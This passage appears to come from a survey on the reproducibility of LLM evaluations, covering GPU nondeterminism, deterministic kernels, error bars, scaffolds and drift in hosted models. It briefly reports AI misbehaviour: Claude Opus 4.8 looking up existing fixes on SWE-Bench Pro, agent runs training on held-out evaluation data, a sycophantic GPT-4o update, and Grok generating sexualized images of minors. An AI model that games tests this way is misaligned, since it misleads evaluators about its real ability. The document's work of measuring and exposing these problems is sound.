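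Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for anyone who reports a single greedy run. Otherwise they advise sampling many runs and reporting the average with error bars.

### What has to match for an exact repeat

If rounding follows fixed rules, a tester who knows all the conditions should be able to reproduce it without any special kernels. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tried this at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The tests used standard versions of vLLM and transformers on rented NVIDIA GPUs, typically with prompts of 10,000 tokens. When comparing generated text under different conditions, Cankaya made every run follow the same tokens, so that one flip couldn't spoil the rest of the comparison. The results matched bit for bit when the following were the same:

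- the type of GPU
- the software, including the version of each library and the attention routine
- the quantization format and the kernel that handles it
- the number of GPUs that share the work within each layer, an arrangement called tensor parallelism
- the batch size

Two GPUs of the same type from different cloud companies gave identical results. Results also stayed the same when Cankaya put different layers on different GPUs, replaced the text of the other requests in the batch, or installed a minor update of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs. A major CUDA update changed the model's internal values by 1 to 5 percent. For prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size stopped affecting the processing of the prompt, apparently because the software used only one way of dividing the sums, but it still affected the generation of new tokens.

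Batch size can change at every token on a busy server, while the other items on this list normally stay constant throughout a test. Cankaya proposes logging it, which takes one whole number per step. Testers who run a model themselves can do that or fix the batch size, but those who send requests to a company's service normally can't find out what it is.

Cankaya found one case where the usual explanation is correct. Some kernels for models with weights quantized to whole numbers do use atomic additions, and their results varied between runs under identical conditions. Qwen3 8B, quantized with the GPTQ method, gave repeatable results with one vLLM kernel and varying results with another. Cankaya traced the varying results of Kimi-K2-Thinking, a large Chinese model, to the same stage of the computation.

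Atomic additions in quantized kernels may not be the only exception. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3 8B in BF16 on an NVIDIA H100, with one request at a time, and still got more than one text from four repeated runs. At token 280 of one comparison, a logit fell from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the order of the top two tokens. The variation stopped when they turned off the default attention routine, from NVIDIA's cuDNN library, but they did not establish which part of the routine was responsible. A tester should therefore send the same request several times on an otherwise idle machine before assuming a set-up is repeatable.

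The amount of free memory on a GPU can change a model's answers. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. When such a model is too big for one GPU, programs such as llama.cpp run some experts on the computer's main processor, and by default they decide how many based on how much GPU memory is free at startup. The two processors round differently. In *IsoMoE*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) started llama.cpp while another program was holding 4 GiB of GPU memory, and only 3 of 16 answers to mathematics problems stayed the same. When they restarted it without the other program, all 16 original answers came back. Rounding differences can affect these models more because they can change which experts the router picks, as well as which token comes out. Gu and colleagues' remedy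 is a GPU kernel that reproduces the main processor's arithmetic bit for bit.

Cankaya reproduced GPU results on ordinary processors, using an emulator that imitates each rounding step of four NVIDIA GPUs (the A100, L40, L40S and H100). Some GPU instructions use undocumented approximations, so Cankaya measured their output for every possible input and stored the results in tables, one of which takes up 4 GB. On the attention stage of Qwen3 4B, with a 4,000-token prompt, the emulator matched all 71 million intermediate values it was compared with.

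The emulator is slow, covers only NVIDIA GPUs, and does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models. It also cannot predict how some proprietary kernels that the H100 occasionally uses for short prompts will behave. It is mainly useful to outsiders who want to check what a company ran without buying the same hardware. It also shows that the differences between these GPUs follow predictably from how each one adds and rounds.

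### Getting the same answer whatever the load

The most direct remedy is to make the kernels batch-invariant, so that they add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab measured the slowdown by having Qwen3 8B generate 1,000 short texts on one GPU. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55, and an improved attention kernel reduced that to 42. The extra 16 seconds are no obstacle to running a benchmark, but a company that serves millions of users would have to buy many more GPUs to make up for the same slowdown.

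*Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes how SGLang's developers built on these kernels within weeks. In 50 trials with prompts that shared a long opening, SGLang produced up to 18 distinct outputs in its normal mode but only one in the new deterministic mode. The average slowdown with the two fastest attention routines was 34 percent. The deterministic mode also makes sampling repeatable above temperature zero by tying the random numbers to a seed for each request. At launch, it did not support mixture-of-experts models.

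The slowdown from deterministic inference depends heavily on the workload. Gond and colleagues tested a server generating 931 tokens a second for 11 requests. When one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, SGLang ran the whole batch through the slower kernels, and output fell to 415 tokens a second. Xin and colleagues tested larger models on four GPUs under various loads and found that SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per token as its normal mode. For vLLM's equivalent, the range was 2.8 to 10.3 times.

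Researchers have since found faster approaches. LLM-42, a system by Gond and colleagues, generates text with the ordinary fast kernels and checks it every few dozen tokens by recomputing the latest stretch in a batch of fixed shape, which always gives the same result. If a token differs, the system goes back to the last one that matched and continues from there. More than half of the requests they tested never needed correction. Only requests that need a repeatable answer go through the check, so an evaluator could ask for it while other users of the same server still get nearly full speed.

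Another approach keeps the shape of the batch constant without changing the kernels. Inference software often pads shorter prompts to the length of the longest one in the batch, so one long prompt can change how the kernels divide the sums for all the others. BlockLock prevents this by giving each prompt a row of fixed width in a batch of fixed size. Qi and colleagues tested it on five models and three types of GPU, keeping one request the same and changing the others in its batch. Two runs gave the same text 53 percent of the time under ordinary batching and every time under BlockLock. The main version of BlockLock added less than 1 percent to the running time in PyTorch, a general-purpose machine learning library, and 5 to 7 percent in vLLM. The slowdown was greater for long prompts and for batches of prompts with very uneven lengths, where more of each row is padding.

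*CoRun* (2026) also relies on padding, but it processes each prompt separately and then generates text in a batch with a fixed number of places. Qi and colleagues' imitation of it took about three times as long as BlockLock. This comparison disadvantages CoRun, because they sent only four requests to a system with 256 places, and a busy server would fill many more.

*Detent*, from November 2026, comes closest to offering batch invariance for any load at normal speed. Xin and colleagues observed that many fast kernels are batch-invariant by themselves. However, inference software chooses the kernel and its settings based on the batch. Detent finds the smallest set of values that must stay constant to prevent this, then tunes those values for the expected workload. When tuned for each load, it took 4 to 17 percent longer per token than the standard software.

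Some developers now build in batch invariance from the start. Cankaya reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, wrote batch-invariant kernels for its V4 models and describes the overhead as minimal. If other developers do the same, changes in server load may soon no longer justify differences in a model's answers.

### Getting the same answer on different hardware

All the methods for handling load work within one set-up. Batch-invariant kernels don't ensure that an outside group using A100s will match results a developer got on H100s, because different generations of GPU may add numbers in a different order and round differently inside their fastest circuits.

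One way round this is to make the rounding errors so small that they rarely change a token. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast stores the weights in 16 bits but converts them to 32 bits, one layer at a time, for calculation. It uses 34 percent less memory than working in FP32 throughout, and fewer than 3.4 percent of answers diverged in their tests. But it is very slow, because GPUs do 16-bit arithmetic much faster than 32-bit. In *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) measured 4.2 to 13.1 times the usual time per token.

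Zhu and colleagues traced most of the error to a rounding step between kernels. The main kernels already do their sums in 32 bits and round to 16 only when they pass on the result. Two slightly different sums can then fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary and end up a whole 16-bit step apart. The researchers' system, HEAL, preserves more of each result at this step. For matrix multiplications, it stores the part lost to rounding as a second 16-bit number, multiplies both parts on the fast 16-bit circuits and adds the results.

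HEAL was tested on 4,500 medical, legal and financial problems, using two types of NVIDIA GPU and one type of AMD GPU. In BF16, 8 to 17 percent of a model's answers differed from those of a 32-bit reference run. With HEAL, 0.06 to 0.10 percent differed, but each token took 70 to 120 percent longer.

HEAL's designers argue that exact agreement is unnecessary, because below a certain level of error answers almost never flip. Cooper and colleagues dispute that such a level exists. In their measurements, each tenfold reduction in error makes flips ten times rarer, with no point at which they stop. HEAL's own results fit that account better. For Qwen3 8B, the mean squared error fell by a factor of about 25,000, so the typical error, its square root, fell about 160-fold. Answer flips also fell about 160-fold, from 9.70 to 0.06 percent. HEAL cannot guarantee an exact repeat, but it may still be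 good enough for most purposes, since six changed answers in 10,000 would be negligible next to the sampling error of nearly any benchmark.

ReproFuse, a system by Cooper and colleagues, aims for exact agreement by replacing the kernels for a model's linear layers, the large matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation. The new kernels add numbers in an order that depends only on the size of the matrices, not on the GPU or its load. They also avoid the GPU's specialized matrix circuits, whose rounding changes between generations, and use basic multiply-and-add instructions that follow a published standard exactly. The linear layers produced bit-for-bit identical results on the A100, L40S and H100, three generations of NVIDIA GPU. In the same test, none of the seven matrix calculations matched on all three GPUs with LayerCast.

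The team then ran three complete models on four benchmarks, for twelve combinations. In ordinary BF16, between 31 and 100 percent of problems produced different text on at least one pair of GPUs. LayerCast left some differences in five of the twelve combinations, affecting at most 0.51 percent of problems. ReproFuse left one difference, on a GSM8K question where Qwen3 4B produced a different token on the H100 but reached the same final answer. The team traced this difference to the attention kernel, which ReproFuse does not replace. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, but it is probably slower than ordinary BF16 because it does not use the fastest circuits.

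The figures in the table come from different models, machines and workloads, so they give only a rough idea of relative cost.

| Remedy | What stays the same | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | Exact output under any load, on one set-up | 42 seconds instead of 26 |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Exact output under any load, on one set-up | 34% slower on average at launch; 1.6 to 6.3 times the time per token in later tests |
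| LLM-42 | Exact output for chosen requests, on one set-up | Rises with the share of requests that need it |
| BlockLock | Exact output whatever the neighboring requests, on one set-up with a fixed batch size | Under 1% in PyTorch and 5 to 7% in vLLM; more with heavy padding |
| Detent | Exact output under any load, on one set-up with fixed settings | 4 to 17% more time per token |
| LayerCast | Nearly always the same text on different GPUs | 4.2 to 13.1 times the time per token |
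| HEAL | The 32-bit reference answer in at least 99.9% of cases, on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs | 70 to 120% more time per token |
| ReproFuse | Exact linear layers on three NVIDIA generations; the same text in all but one tested case | 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast |

A deterministic mode on one type of GPU is enough for most evaluators who have the weights. It lets them rerun a test and know that any change in the output comes from something they changed. Getting identical outputs on different hardware matters more when two organizations need to compare individual outputs and cannot use the same machines.

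### A date that looked like hardware noise

Cooper and colleagues also found differences caused by the prompt rather than by arithmetic. The prompt template for Meta's Llama 3.2 inserts a date into the system prompt. Some of the team's test runs continued past midnight, so the model received different dates under the same settings. As a result, up to 37.6 percent of prompts gave different outputs on different GPUs when they would otherwise have matched. The date change also caused outputs to differ between runs with different seeds on the same GPU, and it affected ReproFuse as much as the ordinary software.

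The team used one fixed date in all its reported experiments. The other two models' templates contained no date, so a tester who had checked only those would have missed the problem. Comparing the exact input tokens for each run before comparing the outputs would have exposed it.

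## When a repeated result supports the same conclusion

Suppose an evaluator runs a model on a 200-question benchmark, using greedy decoding on a deterministic set-up, and the model gets 140 questions right. Every rerun produces the same 140 correct answers. The evaluator can be confident that the computation is stable, but not that the model would get 70 percent of similar questions right, because every rerun used the same 200 questions.

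If the items are an independent sample from a large pool of similar questions, the earlier formula for sampled answers, √(p(1 − p)/n), also gives the standard error from the choice of items:

SE = √(0.7 × 0.3/200) ≈ 0.032

or about 3.2 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing this number next to every score. Here it gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 64 to 76 percent. A slightly luckier choice of questions could have given 146 correct answers and a slightly unluckier one 134, and either result would have repeated just as perfectly.

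This error matters only if the claim goes beyond the 200 items. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider set of similar questions). A deterministic rerun can confirm benchmark accuracy, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about generalized accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

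The formula is also an approximation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against using it for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. The approximation does little harm for a score of 140 out of 200, but for 20 out of 20 it gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the result has no uncertainty.

Repeating an evaluation exactly also repeats its grading errors. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark built from real software projects, and estimated that about 30 percent were broken. Some hidden tests require details that the instructions never mention, so they reject correct programs. Others check so little that incomplete programs pass. The best models passed 80.3 percent of the tasks, so if 30 percent are broken, the tasks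 they passed include broken ones that make up at least 10 percent of the benchmark.

### Which errors shrink with more runs

When a model samples its answers, chance enters twice: in the choice of items and in each attempt at an item. If the model answers each of n items K times, Miller's standard error becomes

SE = √((Var(x) + σ²/K)/n)

Var(x) is the variance between items in the model's average score on each, and σ² is the average variance between attempts at the same item. More runs shrink only the σ² term. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items, which makes Var(x) 1/12 and σ² 1/6. With 200 items, the standard error is 3.5 points with one answer per item and 2.2 with ten. No number of runs can bring it below 2.0. Asking 800 items once each lowers it to 1.8 points, and takes 800 answers instead of the 2,000 needed for ten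 runs of 200 items.

Extra items help less if they come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage. The clustered standard error allows for this:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different items in the same group, sᵢ is the score on item i, and s̄ is the average score. If the 200 items were five questions on each of 40 passages, and the model got either all five right or all five wrong on each passage, the test would in effect have 40 items and the standard error would be 7.2 points. Miller found that the correction tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

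Prompt wording and graders add errors that neither runs nor items remove. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula for the variance of a score averaged over N items, V wordings, M graders and R repeats. Without its interaction terms, it is

Var = σ²_item/N + σ²_wording/V + σ²_grader/M + σ²_repeat/(N·V·M·R)

Adding items to a benchmark that uses one prompt and one grader shrinks its usual error bar but does not reduce the error from the choice of prompt wording and grader. In Messing's safety and political-labeling tests, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than the corrected ones.

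The largest source of variance in scores differs between tests. In the safety test, three language models graded 141 responses. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance, and disagreements about particular items accounted for another 16.7 percent. Prompt wording and repeated calls each contributed under 0.5 percent. Three graders is a small sample for estimating how much graders differ, but grader-related sources still dominated when Messing dropped any one grader. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, which has an answer key, items accounted for about 80 percent of the variance. A small pilot that varies everything at once can therefore save a tester from running repeats that barely help.

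| Source of variation | Do more runs of the same set-up help? | Do more items help? | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of items | No | Yes, if they are independent | Compare models on the same items |
| Sampled answers | Yes | Yes | None needed |
| Prompt wording | No | Only with effects that differ between items | Average over several wordings |
| Scaffold | No | Only with effects that differ between items | Try several, or limit the claim to one |
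| Grader | No | Only with effects that differ between items | Use several, and check them against known answers |

### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose a second model gets 150 of the 200 items right, a lead of five points. Treating the scores as unrelated gives the difference a standard error of √(3.2² + 3.1²), or about 4.5 points, so the lead could easily be luck. But both models answered the same questions, and a hard set of questions would have hurt both. A paired comparison uses the difference on each item:

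SE_paired = √(Var(s_A − s_B)/n)

If the second model was right on 14 items that the first missed, and wrong on four that the first got right, the standard error falls to 2.1 points, which makes the five-point lead statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The evaluators need each model's item-by-item results to calculate this, but they don't need to run another test.

Repeated runs improve the precision of a comparison between models more than that of a single score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, in paired comparisons, sampled answers usually contributed more variation than items did. Models with similar overall scores tend to do poorly on the same questions, so pairing cancels much of the item error. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 items, two typical models must differ by 11 points for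 the difference to be statistically significant in an unpaired comparison, and by 8 in a paired one. Averaging many answers per item in a paired comparison lowers the threshold to 2 to 4 points.

Agent evaluations need the most repeats. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models with two scaffolds at two temperatures, ten times each, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between the best and worst of a configuration's ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and scores still varied at temperature zero. A two-point lead from one run of each agent is therefore weak evidence of an improvement.

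Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, repeated one task far more often, running six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. The agent had to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and they scored the result on a million held-out flights. Scores typically varied more between runs of one pairing than between the averages of the six pairings. A comparison of two pairings based on three runs each favored the weaker one 28 to 44 percent of the time. Telling the agents apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

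Ten of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the task's data rules, for example by training on data meant only for evaluation. The programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting code when tested on flights from the following year. Fifty-two repeats had given a precise measure of the improvement on the original year's flights, but finding out how much of it would last required new data.

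### Scaffolds and test environments

The research group Epoch AI considers the scaffold the most important choice in setting up an agent benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold moved scores by up to 11 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the benchmark's tasks have increasingly leaked into training data. The scores are therefore poor evidence of how well new models code, but they still show that the scaffold matters.

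Changing the scaffold can also change whether one model appears better than another. Bjarnason and colleagues tested Devstral 2, a large model from the French company Mistral, and DeepSWE-preview, a smaller one whose developers had trained it with a scaffold called R2E-Gym. Each model ran at its recommended temperature. With the researchers' own minimal scaffold, Devstral solved 63.5 percent of tasks and DeepSWE solved 31.4 percent. With R2E-Gym, they solved 34.9 and 34.4 percent. Ten runs with either scaffold alone would have supported a confident conclusion about how the models compare, but that conclusion would have depended on which scaffold was used.

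Epoch AI finds that the environment, meaning the machine or container the agent works in, usually matters less, unless it is broken or lets the agent cheat. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 and changed only the memory and processor limits. Scores were six points higher with no limits than with strict ones. Raising the limits to as much as three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes and did not significantly change the score. Beyond that, the agent could use methods that tighter limits had ruled out, such as installing large software libraries. Testing with strict limits and testing with none are both legitimate, but they are different tests, so even perfect repeats of one do not predict the score on the other. Anthropic advises skepticism about leads of under three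 points until evaluators have matched the set-ups.

Cheating during a test can affect a model's score more than remembering answers from training. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the existing fix in 63 percent of its successful attempts at SWE-Bench Pro. When Cursor hid the projects' version history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. Cursor sells a rival model, but that model's score fell even further, from 74.7 to 54.0 percent.

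### A ranking under audit

Researchers often turn small evaluations into ranked tables. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) audited one of his own. He had asked eight open models, hosted by one commercial service, to list the rules and conditions in a prompt. He sent each request two to five times with caching off, then scored each pair of runs by dividing the number of labels they shared by the number that appeared in either. All runs gave the same set of labels in only 28 percent of the 127 combinations of model and prompt.

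He then used a bootstrap, which simulates a new sample by drawing prompts at random from the original list, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. He drew 10,000 samples, scored every model on each one, and counted how often each model kept its rank.

| Model | Prompts | Agreement between runs | Kept its rank | Still served in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.1 | 3 | 0.96 | 68% | No |
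| Gemma 3 12B | 22 | 0.94 | 68% | No |
| Mistral Large 3 675B | 19 | 0.80 | 48% | Yes |
| Ministral 3 8B | 19 | 0.77 | 27% | No |
| gpt-oss 20B | 20 | 0.76 | 47% | Yes |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0.70 | 48% | Yes |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 20 | 0.58 | 86% | No |
| gpt-oss 120B | 18 | 0.39 | 99% | Yes |

The data show which model is least consistent but not which is most consistent, partly because the model in first place had completed only three prompts. A model that drops even one place fails the criterion of keeping exactly the same rank, so the middle of the table may be somewhat more informative than the percentages suggest.

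The table also depended on how Sarkar handled combinations he had measured in more than one campaign. He could prefer the campaign with the larger time budget, or keep the earliest results and use later ones only to fill gaps. Both rules are defensible, but switching between them changed four of the eight rows and cut the share of perfectly repeated combinations from 27.6 to 20.5 percent.

He also withdrew his finding that DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models were inaccessible, because his software timed out after 60 seconds and may have cut off models that were still reasoning. Agreement between runs did not guarantee accuracy either. Mistral Large 3 was slightly more consistent than the much smaller Ministral 3 but found 84 percent of the marked rules and conditions, while Ministral 3 found 94 percent.

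The service withdrew four of the eight models within ten weeks of the measurements, so nobody can rerun the study there as designed. The audit was possible because Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs. The audit covers one specialized task and at most 22 prompts per model, so it does not show how often other rankings would fail the same way.

### The dispute over deterministic testing

Thinking Machines Lab treats varying answers at temperature zero as a bug to fix, but Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that determinism is the wrong goal. A model's weights define a probability distribution over answers, so a test that records one fixed answer per prompt doesn't show the range of answers users will get. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a request 2 percent of the time at its normal temperature, a test at temperature zero will probably return the same safe answer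 on every run, whereas 200 answers sampled at the normal temperature have a 98 percent chance of including at least one dangerous one.

Greedy scores can also misrepresent ability. With the minimal scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 percent of tasks at temperature 1 but 20.4 percent at temperature 0. Greedy decoding does not necessarily make a score more precise, either. Miller gives the example of a true/false test on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature 0, the model gets each question always right or always wrong, which triples the variance between questions, the part that reruns cannot reduce.

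The main argument for determinism is that it isolates causes. If an evaluator rewrites the system prompt on a deterministic set-up and the score drops from 140 to 133, the new prompt caused the drop. On an ordinary server, changes in load might have caused some of it. Even on the deterministic set-up, the evaluator knows only what the new prompt did to these 200 items, and would need the paired standard error to judge its effect on others. Joshi and colleagues accept that bit-for-bit repeatability is valuable for debugging, checking that an update hasn't broken anything, and some scientific audits.

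Much of the disagreement comes from conflating deterministic computation with greedy decoding. Systems like SGLang's deterministic mode can also reproduce sampled answers. A tester could collect 1,000 answers at the normal temperature, estimate how often the model does something dangerous, and later regenerate any dangerous answer exactly to study it. The objection is therefore a strong one against judging a model by one greedy answer, but a weak one against batch-invariant kernels, whose main drawback is speed. Evaluators who use a company's service can rarely choose the kernels, but they can still check whether the frequencies of different answers stay the same, which Joshi and colleagues call distributional reproducibility.

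## What the name of a hosted model refers to over time

An evaluator can use checksums to confirm that a downloaded model hasn't changed, but the provider of a hosted model decides which system answers requests for a name such as gpt-4o, and can change it at any time. An evaluator who compares a service's answers in March and June therefore learns about the model only if the name still refers to the same system.

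### From a name to an answer

A request to a hosted model goes to an endpoint, the network address where the provider serves the model under its name. The endpoint passes the request to one of many groups of machines, which may differ in hardware, serving software or the precision of the weights. The hidden prompts, search results, decoding settings and filters described earlier also affect what the user sees.

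Providers update each of these parts on their own schedule. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that providers may also try a new configuration on some users or regions first. Two people who use the same name on the same afternoon can therefore be testing different systems.

Users are also losing control of sampling settings. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company removed temperature and two related settings from the October 2026 version of its programming interface, and requests that include them now fail. Google deprecated the same settings in July. Testers who use Anthropic's current interface can no longer ask for greedy decoding, so they have to sample many answers and compare frequencies.

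### What research on closed models can establish

Michaelov and colleagues group the difficulties into three problems. The credit assignment problem, described earlier, is that it is hard to tell which component produced an answer. The versioning problem is that a name may later refer to a different system, so past outputs may not predict future ones. The information restriction problem is that the service returns text but not the numbers the model computed to produce it. For instance, a doctor who asks a model for a diagnosis needs to know how confident it is, and most methods of estimating confidence use the probabilities the model assigned to its output. The doctor can ask the model to write down a percentage, but that percentage may not match the probability the model computed.

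Their table of what each kind of model can support runs as follows.

| Goal of the research | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that something is possible | Yes | Yes |
| Generate candidate solutions that others can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate a model | Only in principle, if the versioning problem is mitigated | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle, if versioning and credit assignment are mitigated | Yes |
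| Explain a model from its behavior | Only in principle, if all three problems are mitigated | Yes |
| Explain a model from its internal mechanisms | No | Sometimes; may also need training data or code |

The first two goals don't require continued access to the model because the results can be checked without it. If a closed model finds a mathematical proof, for example, anyone can check the proof after the model is gone. Evaluation is possible "only in principle" because, to Michaelov and colleagues' knowledge, no provider does all three things it requires: let users choose an exact version, promise to keep that version available for a reasonable period, and give assurances that it will do both.

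That verdict is a little harsh for some purposes. A hospital choosing a chatbot, or a regulator investigating one, wants to know about the whole product, including its filters. Michaelov and colleagues accept that evaluators could test a product as a whole if its provider solved the versioning problem, though they still couldn't explain its behavior.

An early case of version change came in 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether various numbers were prime. Michaelov and colleagues report that accuracy differed by up to 60 percent between versions, and many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the test numbers were all prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 percent and one that always answered "no" would have scored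 zero, even if neither could recognize a prime. In their view, the update had changed how the model tended to answer, and the test was a poor measure of its skill.

The objection weakens the claim that the model had declined, but it does not resolve the versioning problem, because a change in behavior undermines a replication as much as a loss of ability does. OpenAI has since withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5, so outsiders cannot test them with better questions.

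### A safety claim that no longer attaches to a system

In ordinary software, a security warning lists the versions it applies to, and a hash, a kind of checksum, shows whether someone has the same file that an auditor examined. Ristea and Mavroudis call the property that makes this work referential stability. They write r for whatever connects a name to a system. If i is the name and c is the context of a request (its time, place and user), the name is stable over a set of contexts C when

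r(i; c) = s for every c in C

where s is a single configuration, including the weights, prompts, filters, software and hardware. The same name can be stable over an hour and unstable over a year. Programmers who use the version-control system Git have several kinds of name to choose from. A branch name moves to each new version of the code, a tag stays in place by convention, and a commit hash can refer only to the contents from which Git computed it. Many evaluators treat model names like hashes, although they behave more like tags or branches.

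Suppose an auditor reports in March that a hosted model refuses 98 percent of requests for help with building a weapon. In April the provider replaces a filter but keeps the model's name. A university group repeats the test in June and finds that the model refuses 80 percent. The auditor may have made a mistake, the group may have run the test differently, or the system may have changed, and nobody outside the provider can tell which. The March figure may be correct, but no one can use the name to find the system the auditor tested. Ristea and Mavroudis call such a claim "unbound".

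Ristea and Mavroudis give two real examples. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and the company reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied. In late December 2025 reports emerged that xAI's chatbot Grok could generate sexualized images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of American state attorneys general demanded changes. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem.

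Neither case involved a secret swap of one model for another. Routine maintenance is enough to separate a claim from its system.

### The test of OpenAI's system fingerprints

OpenAI has offered the most detailed identifier of any provider that Ristea and Mavroudis discuss. Some of its responses include a system fingerprint, a short code for the configuration that handled the request. OpenAI advised developers to treat a new code as a sign that something had changed. If the code stayed constant, an evaluator could report it with a score as a rough substitute for a checksum.

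Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 fingerprints between 11 March and 10 May 2026, 11,600 for each of six model names. Four of the names included a date, which marks a supposedly fixed snapshot. For each measurement, they sent 100 identical requests from one American account, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed, so any variation came from OpenAI.

| Name requested | Share of responses with the most common fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
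|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, snapshot of May 2024 | 18.8% | 37 |
| GPT-4o, snapshot of November 2024 | 14.8% | 77 |
| GPT-4o, snapshot of August 2024 | 10.2% | 129 |
| GPT-4o, undated | 10.4% | 137 |
| GPT-4.1, snapshot of April 2025 | 8.4% | 163 |
| GPT-4.1, undated | 7.2% | 223 |

Even the most stable name, the May 2024 snapshot, returned 37 codes, and the most common code appeared in less than a fifth of the responses. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of the six names was stable enough to base an evaluation on.

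The study shows that the fingerprint cannot serve as a checksum. The study is much weaker evidence that the models' behavior changed, because it counted codes and did not compare answers. OpenAI has never published exactly what the code covers, so a new code might mean different weights or only a different batch of GPUs. A change of GPU would alter some tokens but not necessarily the refusal rate. OpenAI's promise not to make changes that affect a pinned model's outputs could therefore be roughly true of aggregate measures such as refusal rates, even though it cannot hold token for token across different hardware.

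An evaluator could probably have put the field to a more modest use, checking which snapshot was behind an undated name. The undated gpt-4o shared 121 codes with the August 2024 snapshot, which OpenAI's documentation said it pointed to, and none with the other two GPT-4o snapshots. No two dated snapshots shared a code. But OpenAI now lists the field as deprecated and has left it out of its newer API. Outsiders can still look for changes by comparing outputs statistically, and a provider could have its hardware sign a record of what it ran.

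### Missing code and changed models

When a published result fails to repeat, the model is only one possible cause. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce 18 software engineering papers that used OpenAI's models, as described earlier. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, they report excluding 13 of the 18 when they checked whether the code and data were complete enough to reuse. Across all 18, they found incomplete materials in six papers, problems with the versions of other software in six, and faulty code in five. Five papers relied on models that OpenAI had retired. Many papers had more than one problem, and three of the 13 excluded papers also needed a retired model, so better code alone would not have made them fully reproducible.

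A change in the model could therefore have determined the result for at most a minority of the papers. For the five that ran, the team repeated the experiments up to 30 times each, with a limit of $500 per paper. Two of the five partly reproduced, and three did not reproduce.

The biggest discrepancy was in a study of translating programs between languages. The original paper reported that 79.9 percent of translations from Python succeeded, but fifteen new runs gave a 95 percent interval of 45.6 to 55.3 percent. The paper did not specify which version of GPT-4 it used, so Angermeir and colleagues had to pick one, which may have differed from the original.

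The team repeating the study could not reproduce the numbers or one of the conclusions of a paper on summarizing code. The paper's proposed way of writing prompts had beaten the standard way, but on the GPT-3.5 version that the team used, it did worse for two of the three programming languages tested. The likely cause is that different versions respond differently to prompts. However, the paper came without full instructions, so the team had to infer how to switch the method on.

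Partial success in reproducing a result also calls for some caution. In a study of finding security flaws, one measure of precision ranged from 50 to 82 percent over 30 runs of the same set-up. A range that wide would include almost any figure the original paper might have reported.

Ten of the 18 sets of materials named no exact version, which left too few to show whether OpenAI keeps its promise about pinned versions. Recording the version would have taken the researchers little effort, and it would have let the team tell a retired model from a wrong guess at the version. Michaelov and colleagues note that even an approximate version and a date help readers know when not to expect the same behavior.

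### When the grader changes

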